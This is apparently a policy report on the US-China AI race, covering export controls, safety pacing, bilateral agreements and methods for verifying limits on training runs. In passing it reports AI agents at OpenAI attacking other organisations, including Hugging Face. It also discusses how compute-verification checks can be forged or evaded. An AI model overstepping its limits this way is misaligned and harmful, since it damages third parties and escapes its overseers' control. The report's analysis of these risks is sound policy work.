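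Bauschard doubts that better models would lead to military domination. Drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, and China might lead in some of these while America leads in software. He argues that domination depends on whether one side can attack the other in a way it can't defend against, such as with a cyberattack it can neither detect nor recover from. He also points out that Amodei fears AI may escape human control but, when discussing China, assumes AI will obey the state that built it.

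Both objections have merit. But an advantage in cyberattacks doesn't need factories, and K3's results suggest that the best American models are furthest ahead in hacking. A small lead could also be decisive if AI greatly speeds up research and the follower can't quickly copy the result. Neither condition is certain, so this is more a reason to watch for acceleration and keep some lead in reserve than to refuse every slowdown.

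### Do chip controls buy time or make enemies?

A larger lead would make it easier to slow down for safety. Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if they stop China from evading export controls and distilling American models. If they then slowed to half pace while China continued at full pace, the lead would last two to four years and provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Anthropic adds that such a lead would help in talks with Chinese experts on safety.

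The race model shows how controls could backfire. If they raise the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 but also raise China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level stays at 0.6, because the added enmity cancels the gain from the larger lead. If enmity rises further, the controls make the race more dangerous than it was before.

A large American lead could also lead to conflict. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. China could see "a closing window" in a lead that Americans may consider a margin of safety.

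The New Indian Express describes a newer race model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the harm from losing control of AI can exceed the value of winning. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. In the model, this ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not when its chip supply falls. The newspaper objects that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing.

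China's leaders may not think a catastrophe is very likely. According to CNA, Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. That makes evidence of dangerous failures especially valuable, whether it comes from American companies or Chinese institutes.

Tone may also affect whether the two sides cooperate. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci writes that China is unlikely to negotiate now that Amodei has called it a "grave danger". He cites a study that found negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though he notes that it didn't examine political leaders. He suggests talking about what both sides stand to lose, which can be done without giving anything up or lifting the controls.

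The evidence that export controls give the West more time is much stronger than the evidence that they make China less careful. They have visibly reduced Chinese compute, and delays at Moonshot and Z.ai suggest that the latest measures may also slow Chinese releases. China resents the controls and lists them as a risk in its own safety framework, but nobody has shown that a Chinese developer skipped a safety test because of them. Controls have been in place since 2022, so another one may add little hostility. The balance could change if Washington tried to build a lead that looked permanent.

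### What does a safety failure cost the leader?

The arithmetic above counts every month spent on safety as a month lost, but accidents also cause delays. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 both followed incidents with its own agents, and it might have avoided some of the delay by containing those agents better.

A developer can compare the delay from testing with the delay from a failure. If a month of extra testing reduces the chance of a failure by *q*, and that failure would stop work for *k* months, the testing saves time on average when *q* × *k* is more than 1. For example, reducing the chance of a six-month shutdown from 40% to 20% saves an average of 1.2 months, which is more than the month spent testing. If a failure would stop work for only two weeks, speed alone can't justify a month of testing, however much it reduces the risk.

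Much of the safety legislation proposed so far would reduce America's lead by far less than a month. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, lists the typical demands: publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if it could. The post argues that meeting them would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. The objection that safety rules would hand China the lead therefore fails against these proposals. It has more force against a real slowdown, which would deliberately give up months of lead.

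A large safety failure would do more damage than any delay. The botnet Amodei describes could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm, most of it to people outside the company responsible. A company that considers only the months it would lose after a failure will therefore take too few precautions, and so will a country that considers only its position against China. However, no safety failure has yet made the United States lose its lead, so any estimate of how far a worse one would set it back is a guess.

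### The case for racing

The Trump administration rejects slowing down. Trump argues that "whoever wins AI, wins". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he also compared warnings about AI to a "global warming scam" and said China would benefit from restrictions. In clips played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States can't lose the "AI arms race" to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially" and America wants to keep its lead.

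Executives and investors have argued for years that the US must race China. Transformer recounts that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

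The most careful argument against slowing down is that America may be able to repair the damage from moving too fast, but may never recover if China gets decisively ahead. This holds only if moving too fast can't cause an equally permanent disaster. Trump assumes it can't when he dismisses AI risk, but many of the people building the models disagree. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has also said that progress should be slower, told reporters that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

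Advocates of racing also describe the lead very differently. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia says that China is "just nanoseconds behind". Yet both men have pushed for fewer restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. If every month counts, months lost through chip sales matter as much as months lost to safety tests, and doubling China's compute would move it forward by about three months. This inconsistency doesn't refute the argument for racing, but it does suggest that people apply the argument mainly to policies they already dislike.

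Anthropic's Dario Amodei says in his second essay that a company at the front can pull others towards safer practices, in a "race to the top". He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger TheZvi replies, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic therefore encourages others both to be safer and to build superintelligence sooner, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei partly concedes. The argument is weaker still for countries, because China's government has shown little sign of copying American safety practices just because American models are better.

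### How far ahead is far enough?

On a trip to Washington, Qian kept hearing that the United States should first extend its lead and then feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, published in December 2026, she concludes that the answer in practice is "the larger, the better".

Qian blames the "but China" bundle, six beliefs that let people doubt the American lead whatever the benchmarks show. Three are about what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data) and three are about what comes out of it (commercial success, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy). If America stays ahead on one measure, someone can always point to another. Some of these are real Chinese strengths, but Qian argues that most have little effect on who builds the best model.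 People also mistake Chinese plans for achievements, or treat one successful company as typical.

Amodei's wish for a lead "as large as possible" and Chhabra's (2025) Senate testimony both support her reading. Chhabra told the committee that his recommendations would help the United States and its allies maintain "as large of a lead as possible". Neither phrase defines when the lead is big enough to use.

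Yet one can calculate how large a lead would be enough to slow down. In the race model, the leader can choose full safety once its lead is as large as the follower's enmity. In the pacing arithmetic, a country that wants a year for safety work needs a one-year lead if its rival stays at full pace, or about six months if the rival slows to three-quarters pace while the leader slows to half. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would be enough for Amodei's extra year or two. A government could name the required lead now and promise to slow down once independent tests showed it had been reached.

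Qian's claim is therefore about politics, and her evidence comes mainly from conversations and public debate. Her claim may not hold after a serious accident. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in August 2026 without waiting for a larger lead, because their own agents had attacked other organisations. But these were brief pauses by companies, and no American official seems to have said how large a lead would be enough to slow down. Until one does, officials can use the argument for getting further ahead first to put off a slowdown indefinitely.

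### The Chinese reply

Chinese officials and state media reacted to Amodei's essay within days, mostly to the part about China. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi* reports that the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a veiled appeal to contain China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the newspaper accusing Amodei of trying to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to shut China out of global AI governance. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that spreading fear, confrontation and ruthless competition would only disrupt international work on AI.

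The next day, Guo sounded more open. He called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", said no country or company could solve the problem alone, and proposed that the United Nations take the leading role. He did not offer to slow Chinese AI development, according to ETV Bharat.

The accusation fairly describes part of Amodei's plan. He wants to keep China behind and supports measures that would hold back its companies. To Beijing, a slowdown on those terms looks like an offer to lock in America's lead. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave the essay general support, but TVN24 notes that they said nothing specific about its proposals on China. People can therefore support pacing AI development without also supporting the containment of China.

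The Chinese reply fails as an argument against any slowdown. The first two steps of the plan would restrain only companies in democracies, and slower American progress would give Chinese developers a better chance to catch up. The dangers Amodei describes also don't depend on his motives, and China's own regulators cite several of the same incidents. The reply is stronger as an argument against the export controls. China has little reason to slow its own development while the United States says it intends to stay ahead indefinitely.

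## Could the United States and China agree on safety commitments and check them?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. The US government says the two presidents have also agreed that people must stay involved in major military decisions. These agreements don't limit what developers in either country may build, and the two governments have not agreed on a way to check on each other. Inspectors could already count the chips in a known data centre, and satellites can spot the largest hidden data centres. But nobody can yet reliably confirm what a rival's chips are computing without seeing the rival's secrets, so a limit on training would depend partly on trust.

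### The first agreements

In November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident, and promised to work together to understand the risks. The declaration contains no thresholds, deadlines or checks.

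At later summits the two countries signed different texts. In Seoul in May 2024, the United States signed a ministerial statement on severe risks and China did not. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive AI and the United States refused. They agreed more at the United Nations in 2024, where each supported a resolution the other had proposed.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before President Biden left office.

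In Lima that November, Biden and Xi Jinping did agree that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement required little of them, since neither is known to have wanted to hand that decision to AI, and neither offered to let the other look at its command systems.

### What the 2026 summits produced

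Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's udn.

Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argues that the two governments need to get into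 the habit of talking before the first crisis.

Bessent set out a slightly larger agenda on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful because neither government can currently learn much about the other's unreleased models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. In the Chinese account, published in Global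 Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only that the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems.

The Shenzhen understanding therefore covers more than the 2024 nuclear statement but has less to support it. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

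At the summit, Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. But afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as quoted in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). A deal between the two presidents could be consistent with both statements, but a treaty with an international inspectorate probably couldn't.

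The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, udn reported. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue cover what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had said he expected a similar subject. No outcome seems to have become public by early December. The presidents can next discuss the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

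Even simple arrangements between the two militaries move slowly. American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents is slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

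### China's plan for global rules

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Action Plan on Global AI Governance. Much of it concerns development, such as infrastructure, data, energy use and training for poorer countries. On safety, China proposes common testing and evaluation, and sharing information about threats. The 2026 incident channel is a small bilateral version of that information sharing.

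Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. The United States is very unlikely to join. In its AI Action Plan, published three days before Li's speech, the White House promised to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Without the United States, which has most of the frontier developers, the organisation could help poorer countries use AI but could do little to make frontier models safer.

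China wants the UN to be the main forum for AI rules because every country has a seat there. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. A month later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

Western governments have mostly worked in smaller groups, such as the G7 and the network of AI safety institutes. The network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. Small groups of like-minded countries can agree on technical tests faster than 193 UN members can. But neither a club without China nor a UN body without American support can check limits on training runs in both countries.

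This dispute matters less for frontier safety than those arguing about it suggest, because the two countries contain nearly all of the leading developers. A bilateral agreement would cover most of the problem, and other countries could join later. The UN would be more useful for dangers from openly available models, which criminals anywhere could use.

### What the scientists have asked for

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on much more than their governments have. A series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety has brought together Western researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin. At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

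In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

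They also asked governments to register large training runs. In Venice that September, they called for international arrangements for AI emergencies and for research into verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that would let countries verify compliance.

By 2026, models were coming close to some of these lines. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and OpenAI were also using their models to help build the next ones, though under human direction. Whether that breaks the rule on self-improvement depends on what counts as approval and help. An inspector would need a much more exact rule, such as a limit on how many research steps a model may take before a person reviews them.

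Xue and Yao give the statements some influence in Beijing, but the signatories can't commit their governments. A larger appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments in September 2025 to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. Neither official text from the Washington summit contains a red line.

### What would either side gain by cheating?

The more a country could gain by breaking a commitment, the better the other side needs to be at checking it. The table orders five possible commitments by how much a country could gain by breaking them.

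| Commitment | What the other side has to check | What a cheat gains |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Whether anyone reports incidents and answers calls | Less embarrassment, and secrecy about its own weaknesses |
| Shared test methods | Whether both sides run the tests honestly | Better-looking scores |
| Published safety frameworks | Whether companies follow them | Weeks or months of testing time |
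| Common red lines | What unreleased models can do | A capability that its rival has given up |
| Limits on large training runs | What every large group of chips is computing | Possibly the lead itself |

Silence on an incident channel is a bigger danger than deception. Beijing suspended military communications in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore them in November 2023 but used them little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An AI channel could fail in the same way during a political crisis, when a runaway agent would be easiest to mistake for a deliberate attack. Regular test calls between technical staff would help, and so would a rule that reporting an incident is not an admission of fault.

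American testers can check Chinese results on shared tests by running the open-weight models themselves, but Chinese testers can't do the same with closed American models. Some tests are also dangerous to share. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains expert knowledge about making one, and a set of unpublished software flaws could be used in cyberattacks. Governments could keep the tasks in these tests secret and share the methods, such as how long to let a model work and which tools to give it.

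Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, but only insiders know whether the company follows it. Within one country, outside auditors and protected whistleblowers can reveal some of what insiders know, but a rival government would still have to decide whether to believe them.

Common red lines are harder to check, because a dangerous model may exist for months before its developer releases it. A promise to keep humans in control of military AI is even harder to check, because a weapon that waits for a human order can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can change one into the other in seconds. In wartime, a side that removed the human would act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could start relying on machine recommendations, so a country might break this promise gradually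 without deciding to.

A country could gain the most by cheating on training limits. Suppose both countries agree to work at half their normal pace, and one secretly continues at full pace. It gains half a month of progress for every month it avoids detection. If inspectors catch it after three months, it has gained a month and a half. If they take a year, it has gained six months, enough to erase the present American lead if China cheated or double it if the United States did.

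Inspectors therefore have to catch a violation before it changes who is ahead, but not immediately. A country with a long lead can accept slower inspections than one with a short lead. Because China is behind, it would have good reason to ask for stricter checks on American developers than the United States would need on Chinese ones.

### Counting and finding the chips

Checking a limit on AI training would start with the chips, because a frontier run needs thousands of them and few factories can make them. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and Barnett, 2024) describes ten methods. Countries can use some from outside, such as satellite images, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Others need the inspected country's permission, such as visits to data centres, chip factories and developers. The last two would have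 the chips report their location or what they are doing.

Inspectors could use factory records to work out how many chips should exist, and serial numbers to match those chips with the ones they find in data centres. This could work fairly soon for Nvidia's chips. For Huawei's, China would have to show its main rival the records of SMIC, its most sensitive chipmaker.

Between visits, a server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip supposedly in Singapore replies to a server there within two thousandths of a second, it can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. If the chip were in Shenzhen,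 about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 17 thousandths of a second.

Nvidia built optional location software along these lines in 2025. It doesn't depend on the buyer's honesty as long as the key stays secret. But a buyer can disconnect a chip, and the server can then detect only that the chip has stopped responding. Politics may be a bigger obstacle. In July 2025, after American politicians had proposed mandatory tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Beijing would be more likely to accept a design that engineers from both countries had built and inspected.

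Unlisted chips are the hardest problem. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses about 140 megawatts including cooling, as much as a small city, and its substations and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI already uses such images, along with permits, to track the construction of the largest American sites. But a site with 20,000 chips uses less than 30 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory.

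Twenty thousand chips would be enough for a serious violation. At the 400 trillion operations a second per chip assumed in the first section, they would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in under five months. Twenty thousand chips is about 3% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China through 2025. Smuggled chips are probably scattered over many small sites, which makes it harder to train a large model on them, but less so than it used to. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips exchange data about 500 times less often than usual. They tested it on small models, and it isn't clear how well it would work for a secret frontier model.

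### Confirming what the chips are doing

Next, developers would have to report their large training runs. The EU already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. American and Chinese regulators could exchange similar reports immediately. But a false report would be easy to write, so inspectors would need to check the reports against the hardware.

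Measuring a country's total computing use isn't precise enough to detect a single training run of 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk estimates that China can use about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which at the same speed could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁸ operations a year. One such run is 0.3% of that. Even if inspectors could measure the country's total use to within 5%, they could still miss 17 of these runs.

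Random sampling works much better. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory, and that inspectors later examine a random selection of chips. If a share *f* of the listed chips took part in a secret run and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

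If a training run used 20,000 of a country's 2.7 million chips, or 0.74%, inspecting about 400 chips at random would give a 95% chance of catching it. The required sample depends on the share of chips used in the run, not the country's total, so inspection is practical even for a very large industry. But chips missing from the list can't be selected, and a chip with altered software may store a false fingerprint.

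Finding a fingerprint doesn't reveal what the run was for. The developer has to show that it belongs to a run it declared, and Shavit's design lets it do so without handing over the model:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and keeps a record of the code and data used in between.
2. It gives inspectors a hash of each item. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which changes completely if anyone alters the file and from which nobody can reconstruct the contents.
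3. The inspectors choose a few intervals at random, after the developer has submitted the hashes.
4. A computer that both sides trust, isolated from outside networks, repeats the training for those intervals, starting from the saved weights.
5. The computer reports whether the results match the hashes and the chips' own fingerprints, and whether the run obeyed the agreed limits. The weights and data never leave the room.

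Repeating a few intervals takes a small fraction of the computing used in the original run. But two runs of the same training don't produce exactly the same numbers, because chips round and combine results in slightly different orders. Inspectors have to allow small differences, and a cheat can exploit them. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia, Thudi and colleagues, 2023) describes ways to fool an earlier version of this technique. Both sides would also need a computer that neither had secretly modified.

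A purely mathematical check would not need the trusted computer. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A frontier training run involves an enormous number of passes through a far larger model, so this is not a practical way to check one.

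Some chips can already sign a statement about the software they are running when in a secure mode. These modes were designed to protect customers from a dishonest cloud company, not from a government that controls the data center. In 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the secret keys from widely used secure processors and forge such statements, including ones for Nvidia's chips.

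| Method | State in late 2026 | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and energy monitoring | Works for very large sites | Small or scattered sites |
| Counting chips during visits | Possible now, with permission | Undeclared data centres |
| Timed location checks | Available for some chips | Disconnected chips, stolen keys |
| Reports of large runs | Already law in the EU | False reports |
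| Sampling stored fingerprints | Research | Altered software, unlisted chips |
| Repeating parts of a run | Research | Forged records, an untrustworthy checking computer |

Several imperfect methods could together catch most violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers: security features inside the chips, two kinds of external monitoring device, and three methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If each layer had only a 40% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, the six together would catch it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.6⁶). They might not fail independently, because a government that hides a whole data centre defeats every layer that depends on access to it. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the technology doesn't exist yet and that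 nobody has tested other parts against a determined opponent.

### What a training limit would miss

Even perfect inspection of large training runs would leave gaps, including post-training, which was enough to produce GLM-5.3 from an existing base model. A limit that counted only pretraining would encourage developers to move their work into post-training. Counting that work too would require inspectors to distinguish reinforcement learning from serving customers. The two look similar from outside because chips spend much of their time in reinforcement learning generating answers.

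Published weights create the other gap. The two countries could not enforce rules about how people use a model, such as required filters or bans on certain customers, on downloaded copies, so they would have to apply their rules before publication. This would be a bigger concession for China, whose developers and government have committed more to open release, and China could reasonably want something in return, perhaps on chips.

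### The comparison with Iran's centrifuges

Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement is a close comparison because centrifuges, like AI chips, have both permitted and forbidden uses, and the same machines can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which 5,060 were allowed to enrich uranium, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. The American government estimated that these limits increased the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

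The Iran nuclear agreement followed the same reasoning as the example of two countries at half pace. It didn't make a bomb impossible, but it gave other countries time to notice and respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit the main enrichment plant daily, and it installed seals, cameras and instruments that measured enrichment. These inspections worked, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States still left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

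AI development would be harder to inspect than Iran's nuclear program. Iran's centrifuges were at a few known sites, while China has over 100 times as many chips, spread over hundreds of sites. Uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth months later, but a developer can copy a trained model to a portable drive and delete every trace of the training run.

The compute needed for a given level of AI performance also falls quickly, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that it halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years, a training run at a fixed limit would achieve what had originally required eight times as much compute. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly or combine it with tests of what models can do.

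The cases also differ politically. Iran accepted inspections from an international body in exchange for relief from sanctions. An AI agreement would require the United States and China each to admit inspectors to the companies on which it is basing its economy and, increasingly, its armed forces. American officials insist that the United States must stay ahead, and an inspector who sees how a developer trains its models could help a competitor even without copying any files.

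### Threatening sabotage instead

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals could restrain each other without inspectors. They think no country would try to use AI to dominate the others if it knew its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

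The threats would escalate in steps. A rival would first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on its power supplies or cooling and, if nothing else worked, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in this position, since large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. They propose making it more stable by communicating the steps clearly, building data centres away from cities, and allowing more transparency.

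Put simply, a rival has reason to attack if

*s* × *h* > *c*

where *s* is the chance that sabotage works, *h* is the harm it expects if the project goes ahead, and *c* is the cost it expects from retaliation. If it sees a 10% chance that the project leads to domination, and rates domination as a loss of 100, *h* is 10. With a 50% chance of successful sabotage, it would attack only if retaliation cost less than 5. If it came to see a 60% chance of domination, the figure would rise to 30. The threat therefore depends on how seriously a government takes the technology. Chinese policymakers who regard AI as powerful but governable would have little reason to attack an American data centre now, and might change their minds suddenly.

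One objection is that a rival may not recognise a bid to dominate when it happens. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies could miss a breakthrough that needs little compute, or mistake ordinary work for such a bid. Unlike a nuclear missile launch, training a somewhat better model is not a distinct event, and American companies do it every few months.

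Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need perfect information or an exact line, and that countries already deter each other from many vaguely defined acts. They add that intelligence agencies can read a company's internal messages as well as photograph its buildings. This answers part of the objection, but vagueness also makes it easier for a frightened government to strike by mistake, though it may make a cautious one hold back.

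Sabotage may also delay AI development only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but within a few years Iran had installed far more than it had lost. An AI developer could lose a data centre and still have its model weights, methods and staff. China's chips are spread over so many sites that disabling them would take a campaign closer to war than to sabotage. American companies also have backup sites, including some abroad.

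Timing makes MAIM less stable than the nuclear deterrence it is modeled on. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can still retaliate after being attacked, so neither side gains by striking first. Under MAIM, sabotage only works before the rival's AI project succeeds, so a government that fears it is running out of time has reason to act early. The leading country, expecting this, has reason to hide its work and move faster.

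Hiding data centres would also make inspection fail. A government that expects sabotage will want its data centres scattered, fortified and secret, and disclosing their locations would give its rival a list of targets. To keep verification possible, Washington and Beijing would first have to promise not to attack declared civilian data centres, and only then ask each other where they are.
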